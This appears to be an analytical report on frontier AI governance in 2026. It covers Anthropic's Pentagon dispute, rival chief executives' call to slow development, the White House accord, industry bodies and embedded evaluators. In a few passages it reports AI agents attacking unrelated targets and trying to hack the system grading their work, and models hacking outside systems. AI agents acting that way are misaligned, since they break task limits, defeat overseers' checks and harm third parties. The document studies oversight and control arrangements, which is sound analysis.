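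In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, according to a chronology drawn from court records in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Pentagon chief spokesman Sean Parnell called the controversy a fake narrative. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the request was common sense and that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Parnell threatened to end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk.

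Amodei refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand. He complained that the Pentagon's latest wording had made almost no progress on either prohibition (Fortune, 2026). A promise to obey the law did not satisfy him, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because it considered AI too unreliable to use in them safely. It later stressed that it wanted no part in military decisions beyond these two exceptions.

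The government carried out its threat. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company sued.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled against the government on August 27. According to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and that Hegseth's action was "arbitrary and capricious". Her ruling struck down one of the designations and blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors.

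On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20.

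Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of its stock market listing. Because it is suing over the damage, it has a reason to put the figure high. Its business also kept growing quickly, with annualized revenue passing $65 billion by the end of July, according to 刘. The refusal was very expensive, but it did not threaten the company's survival.

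Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence in the record that a value can withstand pressure. The company knew the threatened penalties when it refused, could have avoided them by signing, and kept its position after losing in the appeals court. But the refusal shows only one company's commitment. The Pentagon could still buy models from other developers, so the refusal did not by itself prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. It also did not require Anthropic to stop training or let a rival build more capable models first, as restraint in an AI race would.

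### Telling the explanations apart

Legal duty explains the least so far about why these norms have lasted. Testing, system cards and the norm on reasoning all began before California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and in the Pentagon dispute the government was punishing Anthropic for its restraint. Researchers could look for a legal effect by comparing what developers do where the new laws apply and where they don't.

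Fear of losing staff is a plausible explanation but hard to document. Common Dreams reports that several Anthropic employees praised the refusal, but praising it is not the same as threatening to resign if Amodei gave in. Better evidence would be messages among executives before the decision, or a pattern of companies with easily replaced staff giving up their norms sooner.

If norms have lasted mainly because they help companies' reputations, we would expect companies to keep the norms that outsiders can observe and neglect the rest. Unannounced inspections could test this by comparing hidden work with published accounts. If norms have lasted because they are useful to the companies themselves, we would expect companies to keep them when nobody is watching but drop them once they stop being useful. If norms have lasted because they cost little, we would expect companies to drop them when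 they become expensive, even if they still make the public safer.

A developer that sincerely holds a value should keep following it even when the practice is expensive, hidden from outsiders and abandoned by rivals. None of the cases meets all three conditions. Anthropic's refusal was expensive but very public, so it may also have helped the company's reputation with customers and recruits. Its disclosure of the unnoticed intrusions concerned conduct hidden from outsiders, but several rivals were disclosing incidents at the same time.

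### How the lasting norms differ from the weakened ones

The table compares the practices in this section with two norms that developers weakened.

| Norm | What happened | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders see a breach? | Is the line clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models and publishing system cards | Lasted, with gaps | Low, except for human trials | Mostly | Clear on whether to publish, vague on how much to test |
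| Adding safeguards when danger is uncertain | Lasted at Anthropic and OpenAI | Moderate, or high if work stops | Partly | Vague |
| Disclosing incidents | New in 2026 | Embarrassment and possible claims | Only if someone else finds out | Vague |
| Not penalizing written reasoning | Lasted, as far as outsiders can tell | Low so far | Rarely | Fairly clear |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Lasted | Billions of dollars, by its own account | Mostly | Fairly clear |
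| Pausing whatever rivals do | Weakened | Potentially ruinous | Partly | Vague |
| OpenAI's testing for persuasion | Dropped | Probably low | Yes | Vague |

Cost alone does not distinguish the norms that lasted from those that weakened. OpenAI dropped its persuasion tests although they were probably cheap, and Anthropic kept its limits on military use at great expense. Visibility does not distinguish them either, since Anthropic weakened its pause promise openly and developers seem to have kept the norm on reasoning largely in private. Both weakened norms had vague boundaries, but so did some that lasted.

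Anthropic is a closer comparison because its revised policy took effect on February 24, the day Hegseth set his deadline. The same leaders gave up an unconditional promise to pause and, two days later, accepted severe penalties to keep two contract terms. Neither a general lack of conviction nor a general willingness to sacrifice money easily explains both decisions.

One likely reason is that the two rules serve different purposes. Anthropic can refuse to take part in mass surveillance whatever its rivals do, and the refusal achieves part of its purpose even if another company accepts the work. A pause is meant to reduce the total danger, and Anthropic had come to believe that pausing while its rivals continued would not do so. If this explanation is right, values may be better at keeping companies from doing what they consider wrong than at sustaining restraint that works only if everyone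 joins in.

Seven norms are far too few to establish this. Even if cost, visibility and clarity could each be only high or low, there would be eight possible combinations, more than the number of norms in the table. The cases also come from the same few companies, and most were included because they lasted, which may make persistence look more common than it is. A better test would follow every safety promise developers made in a given year, including those they quietly forgot.

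## What happened when rival company heads agreed to slow down?

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four rival AI developers said within nine hours of one another that the industry should slow down. No contract or law obliged them to do so. How they then acted is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether a shared value can restrain competitors. The test is imperfect because the White House intervened with its own accord 17 days later, and Congress, the public and the companies' own staff were all pressing for action.

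### The months before

Many of the people who build frontier models already wanted a way to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, rather than asking their employers to slow down.

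Early in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He was counting on voluntary slowdowns only as a stopgap, and hoped they would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

Two resignations then brought the subject to public attention. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers want to do right by the world but feel that their companies are trapped, because stopping would let less conscientious people take their place and continuing might make them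 part of enormous harm. This passage, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma. If Benton is right, concern about the danger was already common inside the companies and had not been enough to slow them.

### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Saturday morning. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR later analyzed pretraining loss and also found an acceleration, but dated it to February and did not settle the cause.

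His other reason was the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A large group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

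By pacing, Amodei meant that companies should take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

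His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected that some of this would need government support, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
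3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step relies on a company's own values. The second and third steps, which contain the limits on speed, are coordination in the full sense. Amodei was therefore hoping to use a shared belief in caution to get an agreement, not to replace one.

He also wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. This limits the total delay from slowing down alone, however companies spread it out. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and would otherwise advance at the same speed as Chinese ones. If they slow to three-quarters of that speed, they lose three months of their lead each year and have none left after three years, when the total delay is nine months. American developers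 can therefore gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for only if their lead is at least that long, or if Chinese developers slow down too.

This helps explain why Anthropic called for both restraint and tighter export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on the government the same day to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require testing of frontier models, with the power to stop unsafe ones. The calls for restraint and for export controls may conflict, because China has less reason to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry.

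Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

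### What the others endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI had become SpaceXAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

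The table compares these endorsements, with Altman's further remarks over the next few days.

| Leader | On speed | On outside evaluators | On rules for the industry | On China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower gains in capability, without a halt | Committed Anthropic at once | Common standards and limits, with government help | Slow down only within the American lead, and seek agreements |
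| Altman | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Promised that OpenAI would do the same | Welcomed federal standards, but saw no need to wait for them | Not addressed |
| Hassabis | Agreed with the direction | Not addressed | Details still to work out | Not addressed |
| Musk | Agreed in general | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Altman committed to the most. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He emphasized voluntary action more than Amodei did, though they may have been talking about different things. OpenAI can let evaluators into its offices without anyone's permission, but a deal with Google to train models more slowly might well raise antitrust problems.

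Hassabis supported the general direction and left the mechanism open. Musk's three words could apply to the whole plan or just the warning. None of the three endorsed a particular speed, and Amodei's definition of pacing didn't include one.

### A shared value or a shared word?

The company heads agreed to slow down without specifying by how much. A company that delays a model by a week and one that delays by six months can both honestly say they are taking adequate time. A standard this vague would do little to stop rivals from undercutting each other's precautions.

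The leaders might also have disagreed if someone had proposed a specific pace. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50, but thought the driver should stop. Both want to go slower, but people who disagree that much about the right speed can't yet coordinate on one.

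Still, the leaders seem to have shared more than a word. Pachocki and the 1,386 employees had raised the same concerns before the essay, so Altman was not simply reacting to a rival's good publicity. OpenAI had already stopped some of its training in August, at considerable cost. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This concession was real but smaller than it seems, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors by the end of the month.

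The four also had self-interested reasons to support a slowdown. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Musk had a smaller interest of his own, because Anthropic was a major customer for his data centers. The four may still have been sincere, but these incentives make their statements weak evidence of how they would behave once restraint became expensive and the political pressure had passed.

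Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, hoped for a "reframing of what we consider successful", so that people would judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. That would be a change in values of the kind Emery and Trist described. They expected such changes to take many years even within one large organization, and the September 12 statements mostly revealed what four leaders already thought.

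### Opponents and outsiders

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI. His administration did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Even an agreement among every American developer would have needed the administration's help with antitrust law. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also rejected the international part of the idea, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. However, in November, Amodei praised the White House for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

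David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. That Saturday night he also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation to their own advantage. The dare is a fair test of sincerity only if a company can slow down alone without defeating the purpose. A developer in an assurance problem may sincerely want restraint and still refuse to slow down first.

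The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei's three steps don't include a ban on open models, but the worry has some basis. The law Heck wanted would let the government block unsafe models, which could burden open developers most because they cannot monitor how people use a model or withdraw it after release. But a slowdown that bound only the leading companies would help everyone behind them, including open developers. The charge of self-interest therefore depends on whether the rules would also bind the developers who are behind.

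Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia later said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If that is true, developers have no need to slow down. Amodei starts from the opposite premise, that capabilities are improving faster than safeguards. Nvidia would lose sales under the export controls that Anthropic wants, so it has a commercial reason to prefer Huang's view.

Berkowitz writes that nobody in China was having a similar moment, but this is one American journalist's impression, and Chinese developers may have discussed slowing down in private. Still, no Chinese company was among those that endorsed the essay that Saturday. Emery and Trist's condition that all members of the field hold the value was therefore unmet from the start. Amodei's plan allowed for this by limiting the slowdown to the American lead.

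### The White House accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that its core is "four layers of controls and auditing". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies' main duties are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review reports on how the controls are working.

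No signatory agreed to slow down. The accord included a version of the first of Amodei's three steps, outside evaluation, but left out the limits on progress. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The White House guests also differed from the four who had spoken out on September 12. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk and Amodei, but Greg Brockman came for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google. Nvidia's Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came too, which brought in two important companies outside the September 12 agreement. Their presence probably made a promise to slow down harder to obtain, since everyone there had to accept the text.

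Supporters saw the accord as companies taking responsibility, which Sacks credited to Trump's leadership. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions remained open. Londoño was writing for the Cato Institute, which generally favors light regulation. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start.

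Trump argued for self-policing because models are so complex that outsiders have trouble getting into them. Complexity is a good reason to use expert inspectors, as the nuclear industry does, but a weaker reason to do without penalties. The accord itself provides for outside evaluation. Trump also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misuse models. These agencies can pursue a crime after it happens, but they have no role in deciding whether a developer is moving too fast.

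Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek's commentary objected that morality was perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic had accepted heavy penalties on moral grounds that same year. But Anthropic was keeping to two fairly clear limits of its own, whereas companies can disagree widely about what the accord requires.

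The critics gained a better argument on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is accurate, OpenAI staff recognized the danger and said so, but lacked the power to stop the work. The accord is meant to give oversight staff that power, but the executives who would have to hand it over also decide whether they have done so.

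### What had changed by early December

The table sets Amodei's three proposals beside what followed.

| Proposal | In the September accord | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluation, without penalties | Evaluators at work inside Anthropic |
| Common limits on speed among developers in democracies | Nothing | No common limit; Anthropic adopted a short waiting period of its own |
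| Agreement with China | Nothing | Steps toward an incident hotline, but no agreement on speed |

Anthropic's waiting period is the most specific pacing measure to come out of the episode. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but announced several voluntary measures. Under the main one, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

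Häggström found this so inadequate that he revised his driving metaphor from 50 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie ahead once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make research 20 percent faster. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back by only 2.3 days per model, or two weeks over six generations. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days per model, or six weeks in all.

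Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, which is fair. Its main advantage is its fixed length, which would let evaluators inside the company check whether staff had used a new model on day ten, and let other developers copy the rule or lengthen the wait. Developers would still have to agree on which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities.

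OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, after the agreement, in response to a security failure of its own. It had already paused training in August, before Amodei's essay appeared. The agreement is therefore not needed to explain the second pause.

The companies kept releasing products and seeking investment. On the day of the accord, OpenAI introduced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. It was reportedly seeking its $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These figures and the technology companies' $3 trillion in spending commitments show that companies were not asking investors to plan for a much slower industry. They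 don't show that the promise to slow down was empty, because data centers also serve existing customers and companies sign contracts long in advance.

In November, several governments also issued a declaration stating that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They said they wanted to lay the foundations for safe adoption of AI, which is a different goal from slowing its development. U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that technical advances had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Trump still opposed federal legislation.

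Two months after his rivals had agreed with him, Amodei, the strongest advocate of pacing, was still asking the government to require it. His second essay proposed a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and the pacing of the frontier.

### What outsiders cannot see

Whether the agreement slowed AI depends on how fast the companies would have gone without it. Outsiders can see when a model comes out, but not whether it could have come out a month earlier. They rarely know when a training run begins, how large it is, or why it ends. One company could have postponed a run in October out of concern for safety, and another could have started a bigger one, without outsiders knowing about either.

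Three months is also a short trial. A model released in November may have finished much of its training before September 12, and leases signed years ago still determine how much computing power arrives this winter. METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss figures doesn't help much either, because it includes only one bend in the trend, in February, and so can't show a separate change in September.

The embedded evaluators could eventually supply better evidence by comparing a company's plans from August with what it did. They could report whether any company held back a model or shrank a training run for safety while a rival went ahead. One well-documented case would be more informative than many public statements.

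### Did the agreement make later steps possible?

Amodei's answer to people who consider all this too little is a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads others to copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, values can spread between rivals without an agreement, because skilled staff choose to work for companies that share them.

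Altman's promise to bring in evaluators fits this account well, since it came within hours of Anthropic's own and no law required it. Amodei also notes that the White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. The two companies' chief scientists would also have been less likely to exchange data in November if OpenAI and Anthropic had still disagreed about whether to slow down at all.

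But admitting evaluators is a much easier practice to spread than slowing down. A company can admit evaluators without losing its place in the race, and doing so helps it recruit. If it slows down, it may lose the lead that attracts recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a related objection. Anthropic pulls other companies toward better practices by staying near the front, but this also pushes them to build more powerful AI sooner. Amodei concedes this tension. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired at Anthropic, which would make recruits seem to care about it more than they do.

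The accord is harder to credit to the company heads' agreement, because it also followed a run of security failures that would have put pressure on the White House anyway. The accord may even have made a slowdown less likely, if legislators conclude that the companies have now dealt with the problem. In other industries, joining a voluntary program has relieved political pressure on companies.

The agreement probably helped with the steps that let companies check on one another, which an assurance problem calls for. It did much less to produce restraint. Four leaders had said they wanted to go slower, but the one clear rule that followed came from a single company and would delay its research by perhaps a few days per model. The agreement did not remove the obstacles that the 1,386 employees had described in July. The companies still had no common limit, no settled way to verify one, and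 no assurance that Chinese developers would keep to it.

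## What institutions can carry shared values?

Emery and Trist expected shared values to operate through an organizational matrix, with a protected place to work out ground rules and a separate process to give those rules authority. By late 2026, several institutions in frontier AI did part of this, but none did all of it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's closest equivalent to the protected meeting place. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Amazon and Meta were also members by June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement to a House subcommittee by the forum's executive director. He did not list xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer as a member.

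Members of the Frontier Model Forum fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives, according to the forum's *Our mission*. It does not lobby, and in that respect it is more like INPO than the chemical industry's association.

All members of the Frontier Model Forum have joined its private channel for exchanging information. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, they tell one another about flaws in their models' safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared information about security flaws, better safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). A company that learns of a jailbreak can protect its own model before anyone tries the trick on it. The forum also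 planned to try sharing information with non-member developers.

That April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Meserole treats this as a safety problem, because the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, and the members were cooperating against outsiders, which is much easier than telling a fellow member something that would help it catch up.

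In 2024, the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models endanger the public and to publish guidelines for dealing with the danger. The applicant also had to show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of funding. The forum thus used values to decide who belonged, as a matrix should.

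But these criteria are tests for entry and don't mention inspections, penalties or expulsion. The four companies that reviewers criticized in July 2026 for weakening their promises to pause are all connected to the forum (Google DeepMind through its parent), and the criteria don't provide for any response to such a retreat. A company expelled from the forum would lose some useful information and reputation but could keep training and selling models, whereas a nuclear operator that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

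The forum also has the wrong mix of members for a matrix, because they all compete for the same role. A project described in ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) comes closer, because it invites industry, government, academia and civil society to write a common framework by consensus. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accredits bodies that write technical standards.) But such a standard binds nobody unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it.

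### A standards body modeled on Wall Street's

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) made a more ambitious proposal: that the United States set up a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, member-funded non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street and licenses people to work there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. By law, almost every American brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels cannot simply continue as a non-member.

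Hassabis's version would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. A developer whose model passes the threshold becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily hand over new models for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body, together with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests the models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.
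4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States, whatever country it comes from and whether or not it is open.

If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs, which would give them the common limit that the company heads' September agreement lacked.

The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would develop its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Industry would provide most of the money, while the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Starting with the labs' help is reasonable because they know the most about their models, but the early tests could set a pattern that is hard to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts that developers'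 expertise should inform the rules, but its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* insists that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

A developer that refused to take part would lose little in the voluntary stage except the prestige that Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry, but in the later stage it would lose the American market. Developers may want the title while it brings only prestige, but once it also brings a compulsory test, they have a reason to keep their models' scores just below the qualifying threshold.

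According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favored the stronger version, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block models from the day it opened.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the watchdog would be running before the end of the year. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar. They did not, and a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

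OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but Stan notes that nobody had defined its enforcement powers. Little more had become public by early December.

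Without the government, the plan loses its fourth step. The authority could refuse to certify a model, and cautious customers might then avoid it, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

That September, Elon Musk suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let rivals test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Unlike INPO's visiting inspectors, a company testing a rival's model would have a motive to exaggerate the model's faults and a chance to learn how good it was.

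### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators have made more progress than the standards body. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

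OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is useful partly because it breaks down:

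| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings them in | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can publish | Very little about a particular bank | Their reports, with narrow redactions | Their reports, with redactions and possible delays |
| What happens if they find a problem | The regulator can order the bank to fix it | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |

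Evaluators working inside AI companies can tell the public more than a bank examiner can, but they have no legal power to make anyone act. For rivals in an assurance problem, being able to publish may be more useful than legal power. METR now works inside both companies, and could report that each had kept a promise, without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

How much the rival can trust the evaluators' report depends on the terms of the evaluation. Even a one-paragraph redaction may remove the most important finding. Evaluators could reduce this problem by stating how much the company removed and whether the missing material would change their conclusion. The right to ask for a delay also matters when models come out every few months, since a late report may describe a model that customers have stopped using.

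IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who chooses the evaluators. Companies currently choose their own. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if its contract lets it publish what it likes. A standards body would weaken that incentive if it assigned evaluators to companies and paid the evaluators from a common fund.

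### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The best evidence on this comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

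Fewer than half of these were warnings about a particular company's model. Casper and colleagues picked out 211 that were and that also described a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public record of the company's response, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if it was specific and proportionate to the risk, and if the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

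Casper and colleagues found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. Governments did little better. They found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies probably fixed more problems than this suggests. As in the study of the White House commitments, a developer that quietly repaired a safeguard would count as having done nothing, and announcing a repair can draw attackers to models that still have the flaw. The study therefore shows that outsiders usually could not tell whether companies had acted, not that companies ignored 86 percent of the findings. For a rival or regulator deciding whether to trust a company, that uncertainty is almost as bad.

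The reports also predate the embedded evaluators, who could check for unannounced repairs. If the same method showed a much better record in 2027, that would be a good sign that employee-like access had helped.

Access alone may not be enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about failed checks, clear responsibilities, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Neither company's arrangement includes that duty.

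### Voluntary practices that became law

Legislators have turned parts of what developers promised into legal duties, mainly through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act, which comes with a code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Law | Earlier voluntary practice | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publishing safety frameworks and model reports | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
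| RAISE Act | The same | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Testing for severe risks and documenting safeguards | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models; report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

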